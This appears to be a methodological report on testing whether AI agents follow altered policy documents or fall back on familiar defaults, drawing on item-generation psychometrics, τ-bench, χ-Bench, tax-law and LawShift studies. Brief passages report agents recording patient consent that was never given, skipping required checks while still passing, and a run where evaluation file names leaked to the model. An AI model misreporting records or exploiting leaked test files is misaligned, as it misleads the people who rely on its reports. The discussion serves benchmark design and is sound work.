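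A large, implausible change should make the model fall back more often and create more cases that reveal it. If the window moves to 3 days, the discriminating cases are the customers from day 4 to day 30, who make up 27 of the 60. Suppose the model now falls back on 40 percent of these. Its accuracy across all 60 customers drops by 18 points, about seven times the drop from the smaller change, although the rate of fallback is only four times as high. Both rates, 10 and 40 percent, are invented. Accuracy on the discriminating cases alone would be 90 percent for the smaller change and 60 percent for the larger one, which does show the difference in fallback.

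A window's distance from 30 days may be a poor guide to how implausible it is to a model. The results for number bases suggest that familiarity matters too, so a 365-day window could be more plausible to a model than a 3-day one. A tester could check this by asking models which windows a shop might offer, without giving them a document.

Model behavior is harder to predict with invented rules, because there are two kinds. Some require a detail that no model could guess, such as the insurer's subject line in HANDBOOK.md, so there is no default to fall back on. Others add a requirement, such as the night manager's approval for refunds on lamps. Models assume by default that no such approval is needed, so an agent that falls back on this assumption pays the refund as it would for any other item.

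The answers about Timmy fit this. Yamin and colleagues suggest that models may have a weak expectation even about a new premise, in this case that rain doesn't make children eat vegetables. That could explain why models did better with new premises than with contradictory ones, but worse than with familiar ones. So a tester can't use invented requirements as a control group free of such expectations, and invented names and codes would be safer.

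### Whether setting aside a default is part of the task

A test maker can accept everything above and still defend a low score. The shop set a 45-day limit, the agent refused a customer on day 38, and the customer doesn't care whether the agent misread the clause or acted out of habit. On this view, following a policy includes applying the written rule even when it contradicts one's expectations, and a test that penalizes agents that don't is working properly.

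Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, built a benchmark on that principle. Its 1,012 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, go against habits that models acquire in training. Examples include writing code without comments, giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks, and answering ten easy questions with exactly five wrong answers. The researchers admit that such requests may have little practical use, and compare them to puzzles in an intelligence test. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored about 76 percent in both languages.

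A model's success at overriding one habit does little to predict its success with another. On the English version of *Inverse IFEval*, the version of Qwen3-235B that answers without reasoning first followed 85 percent of the instructions to leave out code comments, but only 22 percent of those asking for wrong answers. The version that reasons first scored 80 and 58 percent. So reasoning seems to help with some habits and not others, and a model's overall score would be a weak guide to how it handles a changed refund window. The model also fell from fifth place on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions, to fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval* when it answered without reasoning. At least in 2025, then, ordinary tests of instruction-following could miss whether a model was able to override its habits.

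The test maker is right that a failure caused by a default should count if the aim is to predict whether an agent will obey a 45-day policy. But the failure doesn't show that the agent can't read the policy, or that it would do equally badly at another shop. A shop with a 30-day window would hardly notice this weakness, because the agent's default answer would be correct there.

The right fix also depends on the cause. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy in answering from the passage alone rose from 70 to 86 percent. A shop whose agent still answers "30 days" might therefore add a sentence saying that it extended the window in March, but that would do little if the agent never opens the document.

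The defense is weakest when the change is absurd. A careful employee who found a 3,000-day refund window in the handbook would suspect a typo and ask. A model that hesitates may be doing the same, but a benchmark that accepts only answers that follow the document would mark it wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou would count the same hesitation as a success if the document were a medical page with a dose ten times too high.

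Training models to reject false documents could make them worse at following altered policies. When Arif and colleagues trained their models to correct false customs, the share of correct advice on prompts with a false custom rose to between 85 and 93 percent, but the models became 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to follow a true custom. Yamin and colleagues suspect that training for factual accuracy already makes commercial models reluctant to accept unusual premises, although they didn't test this on those models.

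The experiments on films and doses may, however, exaggerate how much defaults affect policy tests. A page that names the wrong director for a film is false, and a model trained on the right name has good grounds to reject it. But a shop sets its own refund window, so the 45-day clause can't be false in that way, however unusual it is. A model that distinguishes the two cases has no reason to reject the clause. Studies of altered statutes come closer to settling the question, because lawmakers also decide what a law says.

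## The case that altered documents differ in difficulty

A refund agent can do worse on an altered policy because the policy is harder to apply. Suppose a shop changes "within 30 days" to "within 30 business days". The agent now has to leave out weekends when it counts, so it has more chances to make a mistake even if it reads the clause and has no other rule in mind. Other changes make a policy easier to apply. Scores on different variants therefore aren't directly comparable.

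Test makers in education have faced this problem for as long as they have produced exam questions in bulk. Nearly all their evidence comes from schoolchildren and students, and none comes from policy documents, so any application to policies is an inference.

### Questions made from templates

Computerized exams need a lot of questions because people who have taken an exam can share its questions. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate that a 40-question exam held twice a year needs at least 2,000 questions. At $1,500 to $2,500 for each question written by hand, 2,000 questions would cost $3 million to $5 million.

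Automatic item generation is a cheaper method. An expert writes a template with gaps, and a program fills them with different numbers or words. The questions from one template form an item family.

Gierl, Zhou and Alves (2008), in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering*, describe a problem for sixth graders in which Ann paid $1,525 to plant a square lawn at $45 per square meter, and the pupil has to find the length of one side. The pupil divides to get the area, about 33.9 square meters, then takes the square root to get about 5.8 meters. The template allows three payments and two prices, which makes six questions. Test makers call such questions isomorphs if they intend them to be equally difficult. A second template also allows a circular lawn, for which the pupil needs a different formula to find the radius.

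In 2002 S. H. Irvine, a testing researcher, named these two kinds of change. The shape of the lawn is a radical, a feature that changes a question's difficulty. Ann's payment is an incidental, a surface feature that test makers assume has no effect on difficulty. That assumption can be wrong. If the template allowed a payment of $1,620, the area would be exactly 36 square meters, and many pupils could find the side without a calculator.

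A set of altered policy documents is much like an item family. The base document is the template, and the test maker fills it with new deadlines, amounts and names. Anyone who compares scores across the variants treats those details as incidentals, meaning features that don't affect difficulty.

Some altered documents are probably harder than others, even for a model with no default assumption about the policy. To refuse a 38-day-old purchase, an agent would have to overcount its age by eight days under a 45-day window, but by only two under a 39-day window. Both variants require the same steps and lead to the same answer, but the 39-day variant is harder for any agent that makes small counting errors.

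### How much difference a deviation makes

The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, gives the probability P that a test taker answers a question correctly:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured in units called logits. When the two are equal, P is 50 percent. When ability is one logit above difficulty, P is about 73 percent.

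Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, extended a more elaborate model of this type to item families, by letting the questions in a family differ in difficulty. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, then tied each family's average difficulty to its radicals. In its simplest form, the family model says

b = μ + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

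The radicals determine μ, the average difficulty of the family. The incidentals produce ε, a random deviation for each question. The variance of ε, σ², is the within-family variance and would be zero if all the questions were true isomorphs.

A test taker who has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering the average question in a family has about a 62 percent chance on one that is 0.5 logits easier and about a 38 percent chance on one that is 0.5 logits harder. Two equally able test takers' chances of success could therefore differ by 24 percentage points only because they had different questions.

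Half a logit is a realistic deviation, at least for children. Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden fitted their model to a picture-puzzle test taken by 1,350 children. Each puzzle shows a geometric figure before and after a change, such as a reflection, and the child has to apply the same change to another figure. The test had 11 families of three puzzles. They estimated that a child with a 50 percent chance of solving a puzzle of average difficulty for its family would have roughly a 62 percent chance if the puzzle were one standard deviation easier, and 38 percent if it were one standard deviation harder. The estimate is imprecise because each family has only three puzzles, and the 62 percent could be anywhere from about 57 to 66 percent.

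The same data show how easily test makers can miss a radical. Geerlings and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of ten of the families from the number of changes and the number of shapes in each puzzle. More of either made puzzles harder, but the predictions were clearly off for four families. When the model included only these two radicals, the estimated within-family variance more than doubled, from 0.124 to 0.284. Unidentified radicals can therefore look like random variation. In a policy test, such a radical might be the number of other clauses that refer to the changed deadline.

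### Averaging over several variants

Using several variants partly cancels out random deviations in difficulty. If each variant deviates by about 0.5 logits, the average difficulty of n independently written variants is typically off by 0.5/√n logits.

| Number of variants | Typical error in average difficulty | Typical range of scores for a model that should get 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 logits | 38–62% |
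| 4 | 0.25 logits | 44–56% |
| 16 | 0.125 logits | 47–53% |
| 64 | 0.06 logits | 48–52% |

Running the same variant many times evens out the model's good and bad runs, but the variant stays as hard as it was. In a simulation with 1,000 test takers and eight question families, Geerlings and colleagues increased the number of questions per family from 10 to 20, which left fewer answers to each question. The average error in estimating a family's difficulty fell from 0.091 to 0.083, although the error for individual questions rose from 0.170 to 0.194. A tester with 100 runs who wants to know the effect of altering a rule should therefore prefer 20 variants run five times each to five variants run 20 times each.

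If altered policies vary in difficulty about as much as the children's puzzles, luck in the choice of alterations should move the overall score on a benchmark of 65 separately altered tasks by only one or two points. Even if they vary three times as much, the shift should be about three points. Luck matters much more for a test built on two or three documents, or for a claim about a single task.

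Two simulation studies of exams roughly agree. *Item Cloning Variation and the Impact on the Parameters of Response Models* (Lathrop and Cheng, 2016) found that ignoring variation within families of questions distorts estimates of the questions but leaves estimates of the test takers largely unaffected. *Modeling The Variability of Automatically Generated Items* (Yan, 2023) found that accounting for the variation did improve estimates of ability, especially when the questions in a family differed a lot. A ranking of models over many variants is thus better supported than a claim that one altered rule is harder than another.

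However, averaging can't remove a deviation that all the variants share. If a test maker's changes always add an approval, every variant has an extra step that the base document lacks, and averaging over 64 variants leaves the same deviation as using one variant.

Testers also lose information if they use each question only once. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* illustrates this with a memory test that gives people one minute to learn which of 20 emblems belongs in which frame. In one experiment, 208 people all worked on the same nine puzzles. In another, 204 people each got nine puzzles of their own. Giving each person different puzzles covers far more of what the program can generate. But when only one person sees a puzzle, testers can't tell whether a low score means the puzzle was hard or the person had a lapse. The average scores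 were similar in both experiments (11.1 and 11.3 out of 20 on the easiest type, 7.4 and 7.7 on the hardest), which suggests that the choice of puzzles mattered little here.

A test that uses a fresh policy for every model resembles the second experiment, but with at most a few dozen models instead of 204 people. HANDBOOK.md gives all models the same documents but has only one variant per task, so its scores can't show how much of a task's difficulty comes from the alteration.

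### How often families turn out equal

University teachers seem to be good at writing question templates whose versions are equally difficult. Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, analyzed two years of students' answers to questions from more than 300 templates in four science and engineering classes. In most cases, the values that filled a template's gaps had no significant effect on difficulty. An effect was more likely when a gap had fewer than ten possible values, because those values sometimes changed the problem itself, for instance by making a force point down instead of up. Once the researchers knew which templates varied in difficulty, they could usually see why.

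If the same is true of policies, changing a spending limit from $5,000 to $6,200 should matter less than changing who has to approve the expense or whether one signature is enough. There are only a few ways to arrange approvals, and each is a different procedure.

Other test makers have had less success. When developers of a large-scale assessment tried out three questions from each of 23 templates, only nine of the templates produced isomorphs. Five needed small revisions, and the remaining nine needed major ones.

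The largest of these studies comes from Luxembourg's national school tests. In *Establishing Cognitive Item Models for Fair and Theory-Grounded Automatic Item Generation*, Sonnleitner, Bernard and colleagues (2025) wrote 48 templates for picture-based mathematics questions that require little language. The templates produced 612 questions, and 35,058 pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5 took part. For each template, the researchers varied the features they expected to be radicals, such as the size of the numbers. They also changed the setting, which they expected to be incidental, while keeping the mathematics the same.

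Changing the setting often changed the difficulty. Among the templates about numbers that varied the setting, it did so in six of seven for grade 1 and seven of eight for grade 3, but only two of eight for grade 5. Among the templates about shapes, it did so in half of those for grade 1 and a quarter of those for grade 5.

The researchers also found radicals they hadn't planned. First graders' results depended on whether the objects they compared stood in a row or a column, and on whether the answer to a subtraction was odd or even. One template about recognizing shapes produced 48 questions that the researchers couldn't sort into groups of equal difficulty. Experienced test makers overlooked the effect of an odd answer, so someone altering a handbook can surely overlook something similar.

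These results differ less from those of Chen and colleagues than they appear to. Both are counts of statistically significant effects, and with enough answers even a small difference becomes significant. Several hundred pupils took each set of Luxembourg questions. Neither count measures the size of the differences, which is what matters for comparing two scores.

### Using language models to find unequal questions

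Test makers would like to find uneven families of problems before students take the exam. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with language models. They generated families of physics problems with AI and used 20 of them in midterm exams for a class of more than 220 students. They also gave 20 families, some of them the same, to 17 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

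The students' results showed no significant difference in difficulty within 15 of their 20 problem families, and the models' results showed none within 14 of theirs. The student figure is weak evidence that the problems were equally difficult, because only 5 to 20 students answered each problem compared. With ten answers per problem, a test would usually miss a difference between true success rates of 62 and 38 percent.

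Thirteen families had results from both students and models. Three of these were uneven in the students' results and four in the models' results, with two uneven in both.

The models' mistakes could explain some of the unevenness. In one problem, a boat coasts through water, hits an elastic net and stretches it by two meters before stopping. The water keeps slowing the boat while the net stretches, but the problem doesn't mention this. Someone who forgets it calculates a stiffness for the net that is five times too high. The students also did badly on this problem, although it needs the same physics as the rest of its family. An altered policy could be difficult in a similar way if the new rule depends on a fact the document doesn't state.

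For policy tests, this kind of screening can remove the variants that go against a default, which are the ones a tester most wants to keep. Revising tasks after watching models fail them has the same drawback.

### Difficulty depends on who takes the test

The models and the students often disagreed about which problems in a family were hard. Across the 13 families, the correlation between their success rates on individual problems ranged from −0.37 to 0.54. Some of the disagreement is noise from the small number of students. The lowest correlation comes from a family whose problems included a picture with essential information that the models couldn't see. But the average correlation was only 0.16 in the families without pictures.

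A question shows differential item functioning when people with the same overall ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In the Rasch model, the question would need a separate difficulty value, b, for each group. Test makers usually take this as a warning that the question measures something it shouldn't, such as whether a child recognizes the object in a drawing. Sonnleitner and colleagues looked for the same effect in individual features of their templates and found differences between pupils of different cultural backgrounds that language skills didn't explain.

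One of their radicals resembles the problem of defaults. In some questions, children had to number objects from largest to smallest, which goes against the intuition that bigger objects get bigger numbers. Reversing the order affected difficulty in all three grade 1 templates that used it and in one of two in grade 3, but had no significant effect by grade 5. The change was therefore a radical for six-year-olds but an incidental for eleven-year-olds, who presumably found it easier to set the intuition aside.

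A changed refund window could work the same way. The number is an incidental for a model that reads carefully and has no strong expectation, because 45 days is as easy to apply as 30, but it is a radical for a model with a strong 30-day default.

Suppose two models are equally good at applying policies, but one assumes a 30-day refund window and the other assumes 60 days. Both must decide whether to refund a 40-day-old purchase. In this invented example, each model has a 73 percent chance of deciding correctly when the document matches its assumption. A document that contradicts the assumption is one logit harder, which lowers the chance to 50 percent.

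| Window in the document | Model that assumes 30 days | Model that assumes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 73% | 50% |
| 60 days | 50% | 73% |

A benchmark with only the 60-day document would put the second model 23 points ahead, and one with only the 30-day document would put the first model ahead by the same amount. Neither document is harder in general. A benchmark with both would show that the models are equally good, but one with 20 documents that all extend the window to 60 days would not.

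If a policy test is meant to measure whether a model can set aside a default assumption, the 23-point gap is a valid finding about 60-day policies, though not about general ability. Any extra difficulty from business days or a tight margin for counting errors is separate, because it would also lower the score of a model with no default assumption.

To tell the two apart, a tester needs a separate measure of how well each model applies rules. Rules with invented names or codes would measure this better than cases where the document agrees with the model's default, because a model can get those cases right by answering from its default.

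### Comparing models on the same documents

The obvious reply to all this is that most benchmarks give every model the same documents. If a variant is unusually hard, it is hard for everyone, and the comparison is still fair. The Rasch model supports the reply. It can be rewritten as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b

When two models answer the same question, subtracting one equation from the other removes b and leaves only the difference in ability.

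A shift in difficulty that all models share changes the gap between their scores but not their order. Two models that are one logit apart might score 73 and 50 percent on one document. On a document two logits harder, they would score about 27 and 12 percent, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 15 although neither model has changed. Models with similar low scores on a hard benchmark may therefore not be nearly equal in ability.

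The reply also requires the documents to stay the same, so it doesn't apply when a benchmark maker publishes new variants every year to keep models from memorizing the old ones. If the best score rises from 50 to 62 percent, the models may have improved by half a logit, or the new documents may be half a logit easier. Exam boards link each new exam to earlier ones by repeating some old questions. A policy test could do the same with documents, but the repeated ones would have to remain secret.

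Differential item functioning is a more serious problem because the change in difficulty isn't the same for every model. In the example with 30-day and 60-day defaults, both models got identical documents, but which model ranked higher still depended on which document the tester had chosen.

A shift in difficulty that is the same for every model can still be a problem, depending on what the tester wants to know. Many models may share a 30-day default of about the same strength. A 45-day document would then be harder for all of them by about the same amount, and comparing the models would cancel out the effect of the default, along with any other difficulty they share. The ranking would be correct, but it would not show that every model was relying on the same assumption.

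Comparing each model's scores on the base and altered documents would show any drop, but not whether the model relied on what it already assumed or the altered document was simply harder. A tester would also need to reword the base document without changing its rules, to measure how much rewording alone moves scores, and to choose alterations that make the rule no harder to apply.

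## Whether models need the document at all

A tester can find out whether a model needs a policy document by scoring it on the same cases with and without the document. The score without it is the no-document baseline. If a refund agent decides 95 percent of cases correctly with the shop's policy and 93 percent without it, its defaults were good enough for nearly all of them. If altered rules force a model to read, the no-document baseline should be much lower when answers are scored against those rules.

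Few test makers report this baseline, and Panavas and colleagues don't report it for HANDBOOK.md. Most of the evidence comes from unaltered policies and laws.

### τ-bench without its policy

In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested two OpenAI models after deleting the policy from the system prompt but keeping the customers, databases and tools.

| Model and domain | Passed with the policy | Passed without it | Share of the score that remained |
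|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop | 61.2% | 56.8% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, airline | 33.2% | 10.8% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shop | 20.0% | 14.5% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, airline | 10.8% | 9.6% | 89% |

Yao and colleagues attribute the difference between the domains to the kind of rules each one has. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so an agent that uses the tools in the obvious way will usually comply. The airline's rules are more ad hoc. For example, the number of free bags depends on the passenger's membership tier and cabin, and an agent can't guess that.

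GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell little in the airline domain for another reason. Yao and colleagues think the model couldn't process the airline's rules even when it had them, so removing them made little difference. A small drop is therefore hard to interpret without the starting score. GPT-4o's 61 percent in the shop suggests that its defaults were adequate, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's 11 percent in the airline domain suggests that it was failing with or without the rules.

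GPT-4o's drop in the shop may also be partly chance. If Yao and colleagues ran each of the 115 tasks three times, the drop is about 15 of 345 runs. The airline drop is too large to be explained by chance.

Deleting the policy text doesn't withhold every rule, because the tools enforce some of them. An agent that tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error that reveals the restriction. But no tool checks the baggage allowance. The agent enters the number of bags the passenger has to pay for, so without the policy it can only guess.

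### Newer models

Both models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for current ones. The baseline could well be higher today, because the policies have been public since 2024 and newer models may have learned them in training. Liu and colleagues, who trained artificial policies into models, also tried their method on *τ-bench* and report better performance with a shorter prompt.

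*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) offers a loose parallel. An agent built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B completed 46 percent of 26 business tasks with no policies and 78 percent with five. But those policies included warnings about tools that return errors, so the gain didn't come only from knowing the rules.

*χ-Bench*, by Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), contains the closest thing to a repeat. Its 75 tasks cover three kinds of healthcare administration. In prior authorization, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization management, it handles such requests for the insurer. In care management, it contacts patients and writes care plans. The agent can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents, containing guides to each kind of work and a medical library of policies and drug criteria.

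The researchers removed parts of the handbook and ran GPT-5.5 again. Without the guides, its pass rate in utilization management fell from 32.0 percent (24 of 75 runs) to 17.3 percent (13 of 75), still more than half of the original score. Removing the medical library barely changed the pass rate. Perhaps GPT-5.5 already knew the usual medical criteria or had seldom used the library.

In prior authorization, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with no handbook than with one part of it missing. Chen, Metelski and colleagues report that an agent with the partial handbook checked exhaustively and refused to submit when it was unsure. With no handbook, it submitted the request, and the grading program accepted it. So a document can lower a score by making an agent more cautious, and a small gap between scores with and without the document may result from gains on some cases offsetting losses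 on others.

### Tax law that a model already knows

US income tax is a better test of memory than shop rules, because a model can't work out the amounts from common sense. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had models write programs that calculate the tax for each year from 2013 to 2022. He varied how much of the law he gave the models. He then ran the programs on 2,000 invented tax returns and compared the results with those of TAXSIM, an established tax calculator.

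Without any law to read, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote programs that matched TAXSIM to within a dollar on 97.0 percent of returns. With the statute and the official list of amounts for the tax year, its programs matched on 97.3 percent. The amounts change every year, and applying the previous year's law gives the right tax on only 8 percent of returns, so the model must have remembered ten different sets of amounts.

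GPT-OSS 120B hadn't memorized them. Its programs came within 1 percent of the correct tax on 47.2 percent of returns when it was given no law, and on 57.4 percent when it was given the statute and the amounts. By that looser measure, Gemini's programs were right on nearly every return in both conditions. The same test measured some use of the text in GPT-OSS 120B and almost none in Gemini.

Unaltered real rules can fail to test whether a model reads the document. If the model has already learned the rule, its default answer matches the document's in every case, so a correct answer doesn't show that it read the document. A more complicated law has the same problem if the model knows that law too, which is why some experiments deliberately alter the statutes.

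Bae's main test asks whether a Korean listed company counted as a small or medium-sized enterprise in a given year, which depends on some rules that are harder to know. Still, the programs Gemini wrote without being given the law agreed with the companies' own disclosures 86.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.0 percent for programs written with exactly the required provisions. Most companies are far from the size limit, so a roughly correct rule classifies them correctly.

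The text mattered much more when an unusual provision decided the answer. One transitional rule let companies that had qualified under the old criteria keep their status until March 2018. For the companies it covered in the 2015 financial year, programs written by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the disclosures 93.5 percent of the time when Bae supplied the rule and 34.8 percent when he did not. This difference barely shows in the average over all companies.

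A no-document baseline also requires that the model have no access to the document. Bae discarded a first round of runs because the model had worked inside the project folder, and the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In those runs, the model named the correct revenue limit in every case without being given the law. When Bae repeated the cases in a separate folder, it named the correct limit in 60 percent of them. Anyone who deletes the handbook from a HANDBOOK.md task should also check for outdated copies, which some tasks contain.

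### What a no-document score leaves open

A high score without the document shows that the model's default would have been enough, but not that the model relied on it when it had the document. GPT-4o passed 61.2 percent of its shop runs with the policy and 56.8 percent without it, so the policy made the difference in at least 4.4 percent of runs, or about 7 percent of the successes. But the model could have consulted the policy in all the others too, since it would pass whether it looked up a familiar rule or assumed it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have made full use of the shop's policy, which is plausible, but these scores can't establish it. In the airline domain, the same subtraction shows that at least two thirds of GPT-4o's successes depended on the policy.

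In the tax results, Gemini used a document it didn't need. When it had the statute but not the yearly amounts, its programs matched TAXSIM on 95.0 percent of returns, fewer than with no law. Nearly all the errors that the list of amounts would have prevented were on 84 returns that owed the alternative minimum tax, a separate calculation that raises some people's bills. The statute text that Bae supplied lacked the section on this tax. On those 84 returns, the programs were right 97 percent of the time with no law and 46 percent with the incomplete statute. Gemini knew about the tax and apparently left it out because the text lacked it. Someone who saw only the scores of 97.0 and 97.3 percent might have concluded that Gemini ignored the law.

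The baseline can also understate how strong a default is. An agent with no policy may ask for one or decline to decide in cases where an agent that was given a policy but hasn't read it would confidently apply the usual rule.

Deleting only the rule that decides a case would avoid some of these problems. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) uses this method to check its answer key. A judge model assesses whether an answer still follows from the policy after the researchers remove the rules behind it, and again after they remove the same number of random rules instead. A tester could check a refund agent in a similar way by deleting the 45-day clause in one run and a clause about gift wrapping in another. If the agent refunds the 38-day customer in every run except the one without the 45-day clause, it was probably using that clause.

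### Which policies agents opened

Logs of which files an agent read or searched are a second kind of evidence. For each run in *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues calculated what share of the handbook policies cited in the answer key the agent had accessed. The average was 29.3 percent across 6,750 runs by 30 combinations of model and agent software.

| Kind of work | Required policies opened in passing runs | In failing runs |
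|---|---|---|
| Care management | 82.3% | 62.9% |
| Utilization management | 26.3% | 21.0% |
| Prior authorization | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| All three | 27.6% | 29.5% |

Within each kind of work, agents that passed had opened more of the required policies than agents that failed. In the combined figures, agents that failed had opened more, because care management has both the highest share of opened policies and the fewest passes. It accounts for 36 percent of the failing runs and 17 percent of the passing ones, so it raises the average for failures more than the average for passes. Chen, Metelski and colleagues attribute the reversal to failures being concentrated in prior authorization, but by their own counts care management has more failures.

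Much of the low overall average comes from how the answer key cites its sources. For prior authorization, the key cites points in a decision tree by codes that rarely appear in an agent's commands, so an agent could have read the relevant rule and still get no credit for it. The other two kinds of work together average about 43 percent.

The kind of work also affects how many of the required policies failing agents open. Agents that failed by misreading a policy's criteria had opened only 18.5 percent of them on average. Chen, Metelski and colleagues take this to mean that such agents skipped the policy and then got it wrong. But the low figure is no evidence that skipping the text caused the misreading, because most of these failures come from prior authorization and utilization management, where the figure is low for every kind of failure. If each of these runs had matched the average failing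 run for its kind of work, the result would have been about 18 percent.

Combinations that opened more of the required policies also tended to pass more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across the 30 combinations. Reading probably helps, but a more capable agent would likely both read more and do the rest of the job better. Runs that crash or stall early also add to the correlation, since they open few files and don't pass.

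### Opening a policy and applying it

An agent can open the right policy and still act against it. In *χ-Bench*, agents opened the largest share of required policies, 66 percent, in 48 failures where they recorded something that their evidence contradicted or didn't support. In some of these, the agent recorded that a patient had consented to a program when the patient hadn't.

Agents can also do well without the exact rule that the answer key cites. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) trained a small model to decide whether an airline agent in *τ-bench* should go ahead with an action, check something first or refuse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weighted the three decisions equally, the model scored 0.60 with the governing rule, 0.32 with a random wrong rule and 0.21 with no rule. When a search program chose the text, it found the governing rule only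 7 percent of the time, yet the model scored 0.58. The test had only 85 decisions from 15 tasks, so the true difference between using the governing rule and using the search program's text could be more than 0.2 in either direction. Even so, counting how many of the cited rules an agent saw could badly underestimate how much useful text it had.

A correct result also doesn't show that the agent applied the rule. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that skip a check the policy requires but still reach the right outcome because circumstances happen to be favorable. For example, an agent that pays a refund without checking the purchase date will be right whenever the purchase is recent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in *τ-bench*, where an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

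Judging compliance from the full record of a run is also difficult. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automated methods with human judgments on *τ²-Bench*. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.60 to 0.67, while labeling every run compliant would have reached 0.69. Giving the strongest judge model the policy document lowered its agreement to 0.46. The human annotators agreed with each other in only 65 to 74 percent of cases, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as compliance.

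The researchers propose turning each clause into a separate check on the events in the log. For the refund policy, one check could be whether the agent looked up the purchase date before it paid the refund. That would catch an agent that never checks dates, but not one that looks up the date and then applies a 30-day limit instead of the 45-day one.

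## Whether answers change when the written law changes

Law is useful for testing default assumptions because models know many real statutes from training, and a tester can rewrite a statute without changing the facts of a case. If a model's answer stays the same after an amendment that should have changed it, a likely explanation is that the model is relying on the old law.

But the model may never have received the new text, or may have read and misapplied it. Models also get rules wrong when there is no old law to remember.

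### Statutes that no model could remember

In an early study of this, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) tested the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 100 questions about nine sections of the US tax code. Each question gives a few facts about a family or its finances and asks whether a conclusion follows. The correct answer is yes for half of them, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

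With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 71 questions right when the prompt included the relevant section of the law and 38 when it didn't. With four solved examples, including the section helped only if the prompt also told the model to think step by step.

GPT-3 remembered something of the tax code, though not reliably. It recognized eight of the nine sections from their text. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked it to recite 530 sections from all over the US Code, it never got one exactly right, and its version was closest to the section they had asked for in only eight cases. (Newer models remember far more, as Bae's tax results showed.)

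This partial knowledge makes the errors hard to interpret. In one question, GPT-3's prompt included the list of relatives who can count as dependents, where paragraph (C) covers fathers and mothers and paragraph (D) covers stepparents. GPT-3 worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother but put her under (C). It may have recalled the real code's numbering incorrectly or misread the list.

So that GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory, Blair-Stanek and colleagues had a program write statutes using made-up words. In one, section 1001(b) defines a "soultratessly" as any oxideney or any chastiles, and section 1001(c) defines a "parkinse" as any portle or any frestes. They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether section 1001(b) applies to Alexis. GPT-3 said yes, which is wrong because portles come under section 1001(c).

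No real law mentions portles, so GPT-3's mistakes on these statutes can't have come from following an older rule about them. On the simplest statutes, like the rolang one, it was right 78 percent of the time, while guessing would again score 50 percent. Its accuracy fell below 70 percent when each term had four alternatives instead of two.

In one set of 9,000 runs, GPT-3 made 2,272 errors, and in 2,204 of them it found that a provision applied when it didn't. An invented statute prevents a model from relying on its memory of a particular rule, but the model can still have a general habit of answering yes. In a refund test, an agent with that habit would seem to have read the 45-day clause even if it hadn't.

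Two solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes from 78 to 100 percent. It could evidently follow the definitions, and some of its earlier errors may have come from misunderstanding "applicable" in the question. On the largest statutes it still reached only 81 percent. GPT-3 is far behind current models, so its scores are weak evidence about them, but the method is still useful for estimating how many errors don't come from defaults.

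### What an amendment should do to a verdict

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment with altered statutes, tested five models on legal judgment prediction, in which a model reads the facts of a case and predicts how the court will decide. The models ranged from older neural networks built for the task to large language models.

Han and colleagues split each article of law into six parts: who commits the act, the act itself, what or whom it affects, the objective conditions, the offender's state of mind, and the sentence. They then revised these parts by widening or narrowing the article's scope, adding or removing a condition, or changing the sentence. They divided these three kinds of revision into 31 types.

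No court has ever applied the revised articles, so there are no verdicts to check answers against. Han and colleagues got around this with metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering. The tester only needs to know how the output should respond to a particular change, not the correct output for every input.

For example, an invented article in the style of *LawShift* sets a prison term of up to three years for a company employee who takes more than 60,000 yuan of the company's money, intending to keep it. In this example, a cashier took 80,000 yuan and meant to keep it.

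| Revision to the article | What should happen to the prediction |
|---|---|
| It covers only managers, instead of all employees | The article no longer applies to the cashier |
| It also requires that the offender falsified the accounts, which the cashier didn't do | The article no longer applies |
| It covers contractors as well as employees | No change |
| The sentence becomes five to ten years | Same offense, longer sentence |

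A model that knows the original article and ignores every revision gets only the third row right, because that row is the only agreeing case. The others are discriminating cases.

In *LawShift*, models were reliable when a revision to the law should not have changed their predictions, but they struggled when it should have. The large language models adapted better than the other models only when the revision concerned sentencing.

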